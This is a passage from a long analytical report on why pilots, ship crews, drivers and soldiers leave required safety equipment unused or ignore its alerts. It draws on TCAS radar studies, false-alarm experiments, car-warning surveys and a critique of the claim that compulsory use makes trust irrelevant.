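The largest change is in opposite responses, which fall from 34% to 1%. Most of these came from aircraft that were climbing or descending fast when TCAS told them to level off. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute cannot stop climbing within eight seconds if the pilot reacts in five and accelerates as prescribed. Method A could count this as an opposite response because the aircraft was still climbing, whereas Method B does so only if the pilot changed speed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski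 themselves suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses.

The share that passed the strict test rose from 38% to 55% when the test was repeated at 12 seconds, which also suggests that many of the apparent failures were only slow responses. However, the later test covers only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, so the two groups are not quite the same.

The limits of radar affect both tests. The tracking system processed positions every four seconds, and the advisory messages carried no time stamp, so an advisory could have begun up to four seconds before it appeared in the data. That is a large uncertainty for a test made at eight seconds. Recordings from the aircraft would be more precise, but Michalski and Drozdowski say these are not generally available for logistic, commercial and legal reasons.

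### Pilots who obey by doing nothing

The overall rates also depend on which instruction pilots received. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. Because the pilot was about to level off anyway, one who ignored the advisory and flew to the assigned altitude could be counted as having followed it, at least by the 12-second test. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view among specialists that pilots often delay levelling off until they reach that altitude.

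Climb and descend advisories are a better test because they more often require the pilot to do something new. Pilots followed 24% of these by Method A at eight seconds, and never more than about a third by either method at any time tested. By Method B, 27% of pilots did not respond or moved the wrong way, compared with about 4% for level-off advisories.

Even some of the climbs and descents that passed Method B required no change by the pilot. A pilot already climbing at 1,300 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb advisory passes by continuing at the same rate. The clearest cases are those in which the aircraft was flying level, because any climb or descent had to begin after the advisory. In the 38 such cases, two pilots followed the advisory, 11 responded weakly, 24 showed no response on radar, and one went the wrong way.

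Thirty-eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and pilots in level flight may differ from others in ways the radar does not show. But the result suggests that the 55% figure overstates how often the advisory changed what the pilot did.

Of the pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend advisory after eight seconds, 41 still had an active advisory at 12 seconds. By then, 36 of them had still made no response that the radar could detect, four had moved the wrong way, and one had begun a weak response in the right direction, so slowness does not explain most of the missing responses. Some pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories by the strict test, even though sighting is harder at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster.

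### Nearly everyone leaves it switched on

Records of switch positions are much more reassuring. Pilots can set TCAS to standby, to full operation, or to a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no instructions. They may use the traffic-only mode only after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. Aircraft transmit the current mode to the ground, so Michalski and Drozdowski could check 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. They found 696 flights, or 0.6%, in traffic-only mode, and these made up 0.1% of flight hours.

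They believe most of these crews selected the wrong mode by mistake. The error is easy to miss because the display still shows surrounding aircraft. Some cases were probably technical faults, especially on the 123 aircraft that transmitted the traffic-only signal on more than one day.

Michalski and Drozdowski left flights below 10,000 feet and periods shorter than five minutes out of the count because pilots sometimes switch modes briefly during parallel approaches to avoid unwanted advisories. This is still deliberate non-use, as when the sailor on the Stark muted his warning receiver because it distracted him. If the rule forbids traffic-only mode except after a failure, those approaches count toward the use gap, and the true figure is higher than 0.6%.

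On another 1,715 flights, or 1.4%, TCAS was not operating at all. This figure combines equipment that was broken, switched off or never installed, so it does not measure a use gap either. Airlines may legally fly with a broken unit for up to ten days in most of Europe, or three days in German airspace. Fourteen aircraft had no working TCAS on any of the 14 days, longer than the usual limit, which suggests that some operators were slow to make repairs.

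Together, the two figures mean that about 98% of airline flights had TCAS fully on, apart from the excluded periods. Keeping TCAS on and following its instructions are separate requirements, and airline crews appear to comply with the first far more often than the second, so an inspector who checked only the switch would probably overestimate compliance.

### What pilots say they do

Pilots' own estimates are lower than the radar figures. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries about their experience of advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that pilots did not follow 15% of them, and that 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft.

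The survey and the European radar study may roughly agree on how often pilots disregard TCAS outright. In the radar study, 45% of advisories were not properly followed even by the lenient test, but most of these were weak responses, and a pilot who climbed a little too gently would naturally remember having followed the advisory. If only missing and opposite responses count, the radar figure falls to 10%.

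The agreement could also be a coincidence. The survey relies on pilots' memories, and they have an obvious reason to under-report breaking a safety rule. It covered pilots from around the world, while the radar covered one part of Europe. The radar figure may also be too low, since it counts pilots who were going to level off anyway as complying.

The airline industry has since adopted the lenient test, Method B, which IATA recommends airlines use to monitor their own pilots. IATA's annual safety report for 2025 describes a new system that lets participating airlines compare their results. IATA developed it with EUROCONTROL, British Airways, Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines. The system uses flight data from the aircraft, so it should avoid the worst of the timing problems. The report's account of the system gives no compliance rate, so EUROCONTROL's radar study remains the better public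 source.

Method B is the fairer way to judge a pilot, but switching to it from Method A could mislead anyone who compares figures across years. An airline's result at eight seconds could rise by 17 percentage points, as it did in the European data, without any pilot behaving differently. Publishing weak responses separately would be safer, because readers could then decide whether to count them.

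### What a missing response costs

Most ignored advisories do no harm, because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Kuchar and Drumm estimated the added risk of not responding by simulating encounters in European airspace between two aircraft with TCAS. When both pilots responded properly, the risk of a near collision fell to about 2% of what it would have been without TCAS. When one pilot did not respond, it fell only to 23%.

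We can use these figures for a rough estimate of what a 10% rate of non-response would cost. Suppose each pilot ignores one advisory in ten, independently of the other, and TCAS gives no protection when both ignore it. The remaining risk is then

(0.81 × 0.02) + (0.18 × 0.23) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.07, approximately

This is more than three times the risk with perfect compliance, though still far below the risk without TCAS. A small use gap can waste much of a safety device's benefit if the device works extremely well when followed. The estimate is crude, since pilots probably ignore advisories most often when they can see there is no danger.

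Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at how far apart aircraft passed in encounters where the two came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. Twenty of these encounters involved climb advisories. The one pilot who followed the advisory, by the strict test, passed with 643 feet of vertical separation. The 11 who responded too weakly averaged 331 feet, and one of them passed with only 24 feet. The eight who moved in the opposite direction averaged 268 feet.

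These numbers are in the expected direction, but the sample is tiny and the way it was selected may distort it. The comparison includes only aircraft that passed within 1,000 feet of each other, so it leaves out any case in which following the advisory kept them farther apart.

### Ships' watch alarms give cases, not rates

The Solong, BBC Marmara, Kairit and NCL Salten all sailed with the bridge watch alarm off, but these cases do not provide a rate of non-use because investigators examined the ships only after something had gone wrong. Non-use is easier to measure in aviation, mainly because an airliner transmits its TCAS mode to people outside the cockpit throughout the flight, whereas BBC Marmara's managers ashore could not tell whether the crew had the watch alarm on. If ships also transmitted the alarm's status ashore, a shipping company could measure the gap between required and actual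 use without waiting for a grounding.

### What a rate would have to count in hospitals and courts

Hospitals and courts present similar counting problems. The examples here are invented to illustrate those problems and are not evidence of how large the gap is in either place.

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to scan a patient's wristband and the drug's barcode before giving each dose. Comparing the number of scans in the scanner's log with the number of doses in the medication record can underestimate how often nurses skip the check. A nurse could scan a spare copy of the wristband at the desk and then walk to the wrong bed, and the dose would still count as checked. Someone watching on the ward would notice, but nurses may follow the rule more carefully while they are being watched.

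The wording of the rule matters more in court. Suppose a law requires judges to consider a computer-generated risk score before deciding on bail, and their decisions match the score's recommendation 60% of the time. The other 40% doesn't measure non-use, because a judge who reads the score and rejects it has obeyed the law. A match doesn't show that the judge looked at the score, either. If the score recommends release for 70% of defendants, and a judge who never reads it releases 70% on unrelated grounds, the two will agree in (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58% of cases. An agreement rate of 60% would therefore be almost no evidence of use. The same problem arises with the pilot who levels off at an altitude chosen before the advisory.

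An employer that orders its programmers to use an AI assistant may be unable to calculate their rate of non-use. Its logs could record every request to the assistant, but unless the order specifies which tasks it covers, nobody can count how many times use was required. A programmer who makes ten requests a day might be using the assistant for every required task or for a tenth of them.

### Why the aviation rates cannot be averaged

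The figures in the table all concern TCAS, and they still range from almost perfect compliance to 13%.

| Source | Occasions counted | How observed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Climb advisories near Boston | Radar | 13% met TCAS's assumptions; 63% slow or weak; 24% opposite | Many pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | 1,032 advisories in Europe | Radar, at 8 seconds | 38% followed | Fails some pilots who respond as TCAS expects |
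| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | 894 advisories in Europe | Radar, at 8 seconds | 55% followed; 10% no response or opposite | Passes some pilots who did nothing new |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, climb and descend only | 270 advisories in Europe | Radar, at 8 seconds, Method A | 24% followed | Smaller sample, same strict test |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, mode | 122,068 airline flights | Transmitted status | 0.6% in traffic-only mode | Leaves out short periods and low altitudes |
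| EUROCONTROL | Advisories recalled by 3,800 pilots | Survey | 15% not followed | Pilots reporting on themselves |

Some rows count advisories, one counts flights, and one relies on pilots' memories. Pooling the strict European test with the count of switch positions would give a compliance rate of about 99%, but only because there were over a hundred times as many flights as advisories. A simple average of the two rates would be 69%, which does not describe any rule or group of pilots.

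Even the two climb figures, 13% in Boston and 22% in Europe by Method A, do not show that European pilots complied more often, because the researchers used different tests and the Boston pilots flew under a practice that often put other aircraft within view.

Rates for successive steps can sometimes be multiplied. TCAS protects an aircraft only if it is on and the pilot follows its advisory. If 98% of flights have it fully on and pilots follow 55% of the advisories they receive, both steps happen in about 54% of the cases that call for them. This assumes that flights with TCAS off need advisories as often as other flights. Almost all of the shortfall comes from pilots not following advisories, so stricter checks that TCAS is on would achieve very little.

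## Why operators leave required equipment unused

The most common reason pilots gave EUROCONTROL for not following a TCAS advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. These pilots may trust TCAS in general but think their own eyes are the better guide in that situation. Other operators distrust their equipment, find it a nuisance, can't work it properly, or know that nobody will check whether they use it.

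The way to close a use gap depends on why operators leave the equipment unused. A more accurate device will help if they leave the current one off because they expect it to be wrong, but not if an officer leaves it off because he wants to sleep. A cause works through trust if it reduces use by weakening the operator's belief that he can depend on the equipment. Several of the most important causes reduce use in other ways.

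### Why most alerts can be false

An alert is a false alarm if the condition it reports is absent. A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's rule but calls for no action, like a collision warning about an aircraft the pilot is already steering around. Operators can learn from both that alerts are not worth their attention.

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means that it sounds on 1% of the observations that contain no threat. Suppose also that one observation in 10,000 contains a threat. In a million observations:

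- 100 contain a threat, and the detector sounds on 99 of them
- 999,900 contain no threat, and the detector sounds on 9,999 of them

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1%. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

chance that an alert is real = (share with a threat × detection rate) ÷ [(share with a threat × detection rate) + (share without × false-alarm rate)]

If the detector makes one observation a minute, the crew will hear about 14 false alarms a day and meet one real threat a week. Catching every threat would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to about 1%. To make half the alerts real, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold.

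Designers tend to make alarms sensitive because they assume that a missed threat is worse than a false alarm, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). Earlier warnings of a conflict between two aircraft are even harder to get right, because the aircraft's paths are less certain further into the future.

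When the detector gives no alert, however, it is almost always right. Of the 989,902 observations without an alert, only one contains a threat. An operator who understood these figures would therefore doubt each alert but relax when there was none. Meyer calls this low compliance and high reliance.

Operators should usually still check an alert even when they doubt it, if a quick look can settle the matter, because the alert raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

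### What false alarms do to people in experiments

People respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied how the effect varies with the probability of the threat and whether explaining the causes of false alarms can restore a warning's credibility.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses. In the experiment, 32 students had to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and press a key when the gauge's value left a stated range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

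One group worked without help. The others had an automated voice that announced failures, and they knew in advance whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses.

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to respond to a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same failures, no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
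| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a true alert, and slower than students who had no aid. But they still responded to 93% of true alerts, and Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before they answered. If so, they often checked poorly, because they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms.

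Students with the miss-prone aid answered its few alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. However, they kept watching the gauge when the aid gave no alert, rather than assuming that nothing had failed. This let them catch about 95% of the failures the aid missed, but it made their joystick work worse.

False alarms also worsened performance on the joystick task, even before any alert had sounded. This is odd because the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Apparently they kept checking the gauge anyway. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

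Dixon and colleagues suggest that trust may explain this. People notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms could do more to reduce trust in the whole system. They also suggest that the voice interrupted this group much more often, which could disrupt people's concentration whether or not they trusted the aid. The experiment measured behaviour and not trust, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

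The groups were also small, with about eight students each, and the gauge failed far more often than most real threats occur. Even in the group with false alarms, more than half of the alerts were real, so the results may not carry over to a warning that is right one time in a hundred.

Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a similar pair of tasks and viewed false alarms more favourably. In their second experiment they made the alert more sensitive, so it gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less, but they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the other task than pilots in the first experiment, whose alert made the two errors equally often. In the simpler version of the sensitive alert, 28% of alerts were false, against 44% in the study by Dixon and colleagues. People may tolerate a moderate share of false alarms well if it means fewer misses.

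People do not always abandon a poor aid. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Controllers who did not stop responding

If false alarms reliably caused non-response, we would expect air traffic controllers to leave many alerts unanswered. Their computers warn them when two aircraft may come too close or when an aircraft is too low. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that, at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings are nuisances.

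Friedman-Berg and colleagues based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded. That is a sensible way to identify which alerts controllers consider useful, but the estimates are poor evidence that nuisance alerts *cause* non-response, because an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like a nuisance.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to decide which of 497 conflict alerts from five facilities were true, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late to one, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often than elsewhere.

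A comparison of only five facilities could miss a modest cry-wolf effect. But this evidence comes from professionals doing their real work, so it deserves more weight on the cry-wolf question than a laboratory task performed by students for a few dollars an hour.

The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they had less need to decide whether to trust the alert. A false alert does little harm when a controller can immediately see that it is false. The sailor at the Stark's warning receiver had no comparable view of an approaching missile. False alarms probably do more damage when the operator has no quick way to check them.

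The effect of false alarms may also depend on how easily operators can tell one alarm from another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African airspace, raises the possibility that controllers will disregard several kinds of alert, even accurate ones, if they sound the same as one that is frequently false.

### An Army test of reliability and trust

A direct test of the trust explanation would vary a system's accuracy and measure how much operators trusted it and how often they used it. Wilson, Long and colleagues set out to do this at a US Army laboratory in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022).

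Twenty-two qualified drone operators each flew a simulated one-hour mission with a new aid that alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles. For half the operators, 90% of the alerts were correct, and for the rest, 70% were. The other alerts were false alarms. The operators were briefed to check each alert and report whether a vehicle was there, so responding to the alerts was prescribed use.

The groups' answers on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ. On individual questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more inclined to believe it over their own judgment when uncertain. A few such differences can easily arise by chance in a study with many questions.

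Wilson and colleagues also found that accuracy affected trust more among tired operators. But they divided 22 people by both accuracy and fatigue, leaving fewer than four per group on average, so the result is only a reason to run another study. They had hoped to recruit 34 operators and had planned for an effect at least five times larger than the one they found.

An hour may have been too short for operators to notice how reliable the aid was. If it gave ten alerts, the better version would have made one mistake and the worse version three, a difference a busy operator might miss. If operators did miss it, that would explain why the experiment found no effect of reliability on trust.

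The laboratory also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, but Wilson and colleagues report no results for this measure. Those counts could have shown whether people ordered to use a less accurate aid use it less. Without them, the study provides almost no evidence about the use gap.

### When leaving the equipment on costs too much

An operator can think a device works and still find it too expensive to leave on. The expense may be lost sleep or attention, or the risk of an accident that the device itself could cause. If he weighed all this up for one watch, he would leave the equipment on when

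p × h × L > f × c + d

where

- p is the chance of a threat during the watch
- h is the share of the loss that the equipment would prevent
- L is the loss if nothing prevents it
- f is the number of false alerts he expects
- c is the cost of each false alert
- d is the expected cost of other risks, such as hitting a friendly aircraft

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, h is 0.9, L is 1,000,000, c is 10 and d is 60. The left side, the expected benefit, is 90. With five false alerts in a watch, the right side is (5 × 10) + 60 = 110, so the operator switches the equipment off. With one false alert, the right side is 70, so he leaves it on. With three, it is 90, and he is indifferent.

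The operator switched off because of the two drawbacks combined. The five false alerts count for 50 and the other risks for 60, and he would accept either alone for a benefit of 90. If an investigator asked him for *the* reason he switched off, he could truthfully name either the false alerts or the fear of hitting a friend. The investigator might then fix the wrong thing or believe that only one thing needed fixing.

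Trust affects the inequality mainly through h. An operator who thinks the device would prevent only 60% of the loss expects a benefit of 60, so he will switch it off if he expects even one false alert. False alarms count against the equipment through f, and they can also lower h by making the operator doubt a real alert or respond to it late.

Trust can enter through d as well, as when the Stark's captain worried that his gun would fire on harmless aircraft.

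The other terms have little to do with trust. If the officer on the Hanit thought that Hezbollah had no anti-ship missiles, he put p at about zero, which makes the benefit about zero even with a better missile interceptor. Better intelligence might have changed his mind.

Few operators do this calculation. They learn from experience, which is misleading when threats are rare. On the figures above, an operator who stood 500 watches over his career would hear about 2,500 false alerts and have only a 5% chance of meeting a real threat. He could reasonably report that the alarm had only ever been a nuisance. Most of his colleagues could say the same, even if the alarm were worth having.

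### The operator's sum and the organisation's

The operator and the organisation can also reach opposite answers while agreeing on the facts. Suppose both accept the figures in the example, with five false alerts in each watch. The operator rates the burden of a false alert at 10 because it wakes or interrupts him. The company is only slightly affected by his irritation and rates the burden at 2. Its total is (5 × 2) + 60 = 70, which is less than the benefit of 90, so it orders him to keep the equipment on. The operator's total is still 110, which is more than the benefit, so he switches it off.

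The operator already accepts the device's merits, so more training on them won't settle this disagreement. The company could reduce the number of false alerts, make each one less unpleasant, or penalize operators who don't use the device.

Managers who ignore the burden on the crew may require equipment that does more harm than good. False alerts disrupt the crew's work, and an officer who has spent the night answering them may be worse at noticing a real danger.

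Operators sometimes leave equipment unused because they want to do what it is designed to prevent. An officer who intends to sleep on watch switches off the alarm because it works, and a more reliable alarm would give him a stronger reason to switch it off.

### Warnings that drivers switch off

Cars allow a cleaner comparison than ships because a driver can leave one warning on and switch another off in the same car. No rule requires drivers to use these warnings, so their choices don't create a use gap. But a driver's reasons for switching off a warning may be much like an operator's.

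The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, looked at Hondas that owners had brought in for servicing. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that only a third had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. A general dislike of warnings can't explain the difference, since nearly all the drivers kept the collision warning.

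Annoyance is a more likely explanation. A lane departure warning sounds when a car leaves its lane without a turn signal. Many drivers change lanes on purpose without signalling, so they get nuisance alarms.

But collision systems are also more useful. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which collision warning with automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane departure warnings cut the relevant crashes by only 3% to 11%. Because collision systems are both more useful and less annoying, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in use comes from annoyance.

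The most recent figures come from Cox and colleagues, whose observers checked cars at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, between August and October 2023. They counted only systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts.

| System | Cars checked | Share switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 2,384 | 87% |
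| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

In a similar study from 2016, the figure for lane systems was only 51%. Part of the increase comes from the mix of cars sampled, because Mazdas and Volvos made up about two-thirds of the later sample and their drivers rarely switch the system off. But use also rose in Fords, Hondas and Volvos separately, and it was already near its maximum in Mazdas.

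The newer systems do more for the driver. In the later sample, 99% of cars could steer or brake gently to stay in lane, compared with 44% in the earlier one. Cox and colleagues also cite research that found drivers were more likely to leave on systems that intervened sooner and prevented more drifting. This fits the trust explanation, although drivers may also leave a better system on because it is more useful.

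Vibrating alerts make it easier to separate annoyance from distrust as reasons drivers turn warnings off. Many cars now vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping. In one field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who had a choice preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one, and their lane warning was on twice as much as in a car that could only beep. A vibration is no more accurate than a beep, so if it makes people keep the warning on, the likely reason is that each alert is less annoying.

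Some manufacturers have also moved the off switch into a settings menu. Drivers who had to use the menu were 15% more likely to have the lane system on than drivers who could press a button. This estimate adjusts for manufacturer and several other characteristics of the car and driver, but drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, so something else may contribute. If the effect is real, a small inconvenience stops some drivers from turning the system off, even though it doesn't change their opinion of it.

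An alert can be unpopular even when it is correct, and the audible speed warning is the best example. A driver may already know that he is speeding and not want to be told. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 miles per hour over. Many cars warn at any speed above the limit by default.

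Factory settings may also account for some of the low use. According to the manual for one Mazda model, the speed warning is off when the car leaves the factory. Only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible warning on, and some Mazda owners may never have decided whether to use it.

On most of the newer cars, manufacturers don't let drivers switch automatic braking off permanently, or at all, so the observers found only 293 cars with a setting to check. Ford F-150 pickups do have an off switch, because owners may attach equipment such as a plough to the front, and 14% of those observed had the system off. Some of their owners may have had a good reason for this.

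### Workload, training and faulty hardware

Workload can reduce use even if the operator's opinion of the equipment stays the same. In their first experiment, Wickens and Colcombe had 12 student pilots use the same alerts during both an easy and a difficult tracking task. The pilots responded to conflicts more slowly during the difficult task, although the alerts were just as accurate.

Extra information did not always help. One version of the alert had a middle level for possible conflicts, to show pilots more precisely how serious each threat was. With this version, they responded faster when the tracking was easy but slower when it was difficult. Explaining more to win an operator's trust may add to the work that keeps the operator from responding.

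Using required equipment can also conflict with another part of the job, as it did on the Stark and the Sheffield and would for a nurse who scans a spare wristband to save a walk. People in these situations may not use the equipment as required even if they think it is reliable. The remedy is to change the equipment or the task so that the two no longer conflict.

Poor training affects both trust and behaviour. If the Stark's captain was wrong to think that his gun couldn't ignore slow aircraft, he distrusted it because he didn't know what it could do, and training might have corrected that. The airline crews who apparently selected the wrong TCAS mode by mistake believed that the system was fully on, so distrust was not the cause. The need for training may also grow as equipment improves. An analysis of incidents in which Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces, cited by Wilson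 and colleagues, concluded that complex technology requires *more* expertise from its operators.

Faulty hardware is the most obvious reason for distrust. If a device breaks often, the crew may stop trusting it enough to try it, so it goes unused even on days when it works. Trust may also take a long time to recover after a repair, because a crew that never switches the device on can't discover that it now works.

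One military example does not fit any of these explanations neatly. According to Wilson and colleagues, Army operators of the Shadow drone reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land by hand. A manual landing involves a complex checklist and more chances to make a mistake, so laziness doesn't explain the choice. The operators might distrust the system, have too much confidence in their own skill, or want to keep in practice. Wilson and colleagues don't say which reason applies, how often operators land by hand, or whether any rule required automatic landing.

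### Rules that nobody enforces

An employer can give operators another reason to leave the equipment on by punishing non-use. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. In the example with five false alerts, the drawbacks of use outweigh the benefits by 20. If managers check one watch in a hundred, the punishment has to be at least as bad as a loss of 2,000 to the operator before he complies. If they check one in ten, 200 is enough.

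No penalty is large enough to make operators use required equipment if managers never check whether they do. BBC Marmara's managers could not tell whether the watch alarm was on, so the standing order to use it gave the crew almost no extra reason to do so. The crew could still be punished after an accident, but they would discount that risk if they thought an accident very unlikely.

Lax enforcement may also affect what operators believe about the equipment. A new officer who joins a ship where the alarm is always off and no manager has objected could conclude that the company doesn't think the alarm does much good. He would then distrust it without ever having heard a false alarm.

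## The argument that compulsory use makes trust irrelevant

In their guide to military testing, Porter and colleagues describe the argument that testers have no reason to measure trust because troops must use certain equipment in specified ways, which makes reliance on it mandatory. They name nobody who holds this view and answer it in three sentences.

The argument deserves a longer answer because a test manager who is short of time has a motive to accept it. Questionnaires and interviews about trust take hours that he could spend testing whether the equipment works.

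### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Rules require operators to use the system.
2. Operators do what the rules require.
3. An operator who uses the system relies on it.
4. Trust matters to an evaluator only because it affects how far operators rely on the system.

If the first three premises are true, every operator relies on the system equally, whatever he thinks of it. If trust also matters only because it affects reliance, testers would learn nothing useful by measuring trust.

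Porter and colleagues hold a view very close to the last premise. They write that their ultimate concern is the behaviour that trust is likely to produce, not trust itself. However, they dispute that orders determine this behaviour.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "reliance is mandatory". A sergeant can order a sentry to switch on a motion sensor, but would have trouble telling whether the sentry relies on it instead of keeping watch himself.

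### Where orders work

A defender of the argument can concede that some people disobey orders and still point to units with good discipline, equipment that logs when it is on, and interlocks, which block one step until the operator has completed another. If a launcher can't fire until the crew have run its identification system on the target, they will run the system before every shot, even if they think it is useless.

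Some research on office software supports him. *Conform or Workaround?* covers 228 employees in 57 work groups at a Chinese company whose software had standard procedures built in. Employees in groups that strongly enforced their norms kept closer to the prescribed use and used fewer workarounds. An online experiment with 240 Americans and a survey at a second company gave similar results.

But these were the group's own norms, which can differ from the company's rules. The researchers accept that a group with strongly enforced norms may make a workaround its standard practice. On BBC Marmara, the crew habitually disabled the watch alarm, so stronger group discipline might well have kept the alarm off.

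A high use rate also means that distrust can be preventing only a little use. If operators use a device on 98% of the occasions when they should, eliminating distrust would raise that rate by at most two percentage points. Nearly all airline crews keep TCAS on, so a regulator who cared only about that could reasonably ignore whether pilots trust it. A regulator who cared whether pilots follow its instructions would have more reason to ask about trust.

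The defender might add that trust is too hard to measure. In the Army's drone experiment, standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between operators with the better aid and those with the worse one. If that result is typical, the questionnaires may not be worth the time they take, but this doesn't show that trust has no effect on what operators do.

### Whether operators do what the rules require

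Porter and colleagues reply mostly by attacking the premise that operators obey. Their reply rests on their claim that troops leave many pieces of equipment unused, and the footnote to that claim reads, in full, "Communicated with an expectation of non-attribution."

The secrecy is understandable, because the informants may have been admitting that they or their units broke orders. IDA also works for the Defense Department, so its analysts are well placed to hear such accounts. But a reader can't tell how many conversations "many" is based on, which service the informants came from, or what the equipment was. Nor can anyone check whether an order really required its use.

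Publicly documented civilian cases, such as the Solong's silenced watch alarm and the TCAS advisories that airline pilots disregarded, show that operators do not *always* obey. The best-known military cases are weaker evidence of disobedience because no published order required the Stark's gun to be in automatic mode or the Hanit's missiles to be on.

The record therefore supports a more modest claim than IDA's, namely that operators leave *some* required equipment unused. The evidence is firm for ships and airliners and suggestive for warships. That is still enough to refute the premise as a general rule. A test manager who wants to use the argument for a particular system would need evidence beyond the order itself that its operators will obey it.

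### Non-use does not show that trust matters

Trust could be irrelevant to use even if the premise that operators obey is false. Suppose every officer who switches off a watch alarm does so to sleep, and all of them trust the alarm completely. These officers are disobeying, but changing their trust would not change how often they use the alarm.

In its reply, IDA notes that people ignore equipment and advises testers to measure trust, without establishing that distrust is the reason. Distrust is sometimes the reason, but the officer on the Hanit apparently saw no missile threat, and the man who was supposed to operate the Stark's gun had gone to the toilet.

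To test whether trust is linked to non-use, a researcher has to compare operators who have the same equipment, rules and workload but different levels of trust. She could ask a few hundred operators how much they trust a device, then check its logs over the following months to see who left it off. If those who trusted it less left it off more often, trust would at least predict non-use.

Low trust might not be what causes operators to switch a device off. Lazy officers might both rate an alarm poorly and switch it off, in which case persuading them that it works would not get them to leave it on. An experiment could help settle this. The tester would show a randomly chosen half of the operators an accurate record of the device's performance and brief the other half on something else. The device would be equally noisy and tiresome for both groups. If the operators who saw the record came to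 trust the device more than the others did, and also left it on more, trust would be the likely explanation.

Porter and colleagues call trust an important predictor of whether operators will use a system when failure would have serious consequences. If they are right, a tester can use trust to forecast the use rate without knowing why the two are related, just as an insurer can use a driver's age to forecast accidents. But a manager who wants to raise the use rate needs to know what causes it.

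Measuring trust would be less useful if testers could watch what operators do in service. After a system has been in service for a year, its logs may be a better guide to use than anyone's opinion. Before then, if operators had to use the system in every trial, testers have seen only obedience and need some other clue to what operators will do after the trials.

### Using a system without relying on it

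Even perfect obedience would not make the argument work, because people can use a system as ordered and still do the job themselves. Suppose an analyst takes 30 seconds to search a photograph for vehicles by eye, and five seconds to read the verdict of an image-recognition system. Her orders are to run every photograph through the system, and she does. Her total time is then

seconds per photograph = 5 + (share she checks again by eye × 30)

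If she accepts every verdict, each photograph takes five seconds. If she distrusts the system and rechecks every photograph, each takes 35 seconds, which is longer than without the system. She saves time only if she rechecks fewer than about 83% of them. The log would show 100% use in every case.

The extra checks may be worthwhile, since two searches can find things that one would miss. But a planner who bought the system to halve the number of analysts would badly underestimate how many he needed, and he could not detect the error from the use rate.

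Research on compulsory office software gives the argument some support. The usual models of technology acceptance hold that people intend to adopt a system if they find it useful and easy to use, but researchers had tested those models mostly where people could choose. In *Do I really have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) reported a field study in banking, where employees had no choice, and found that the relationships in the models were different. A defender of the argument can fairly conclude that findings about voluntary users may not apply to soldiers under orders.

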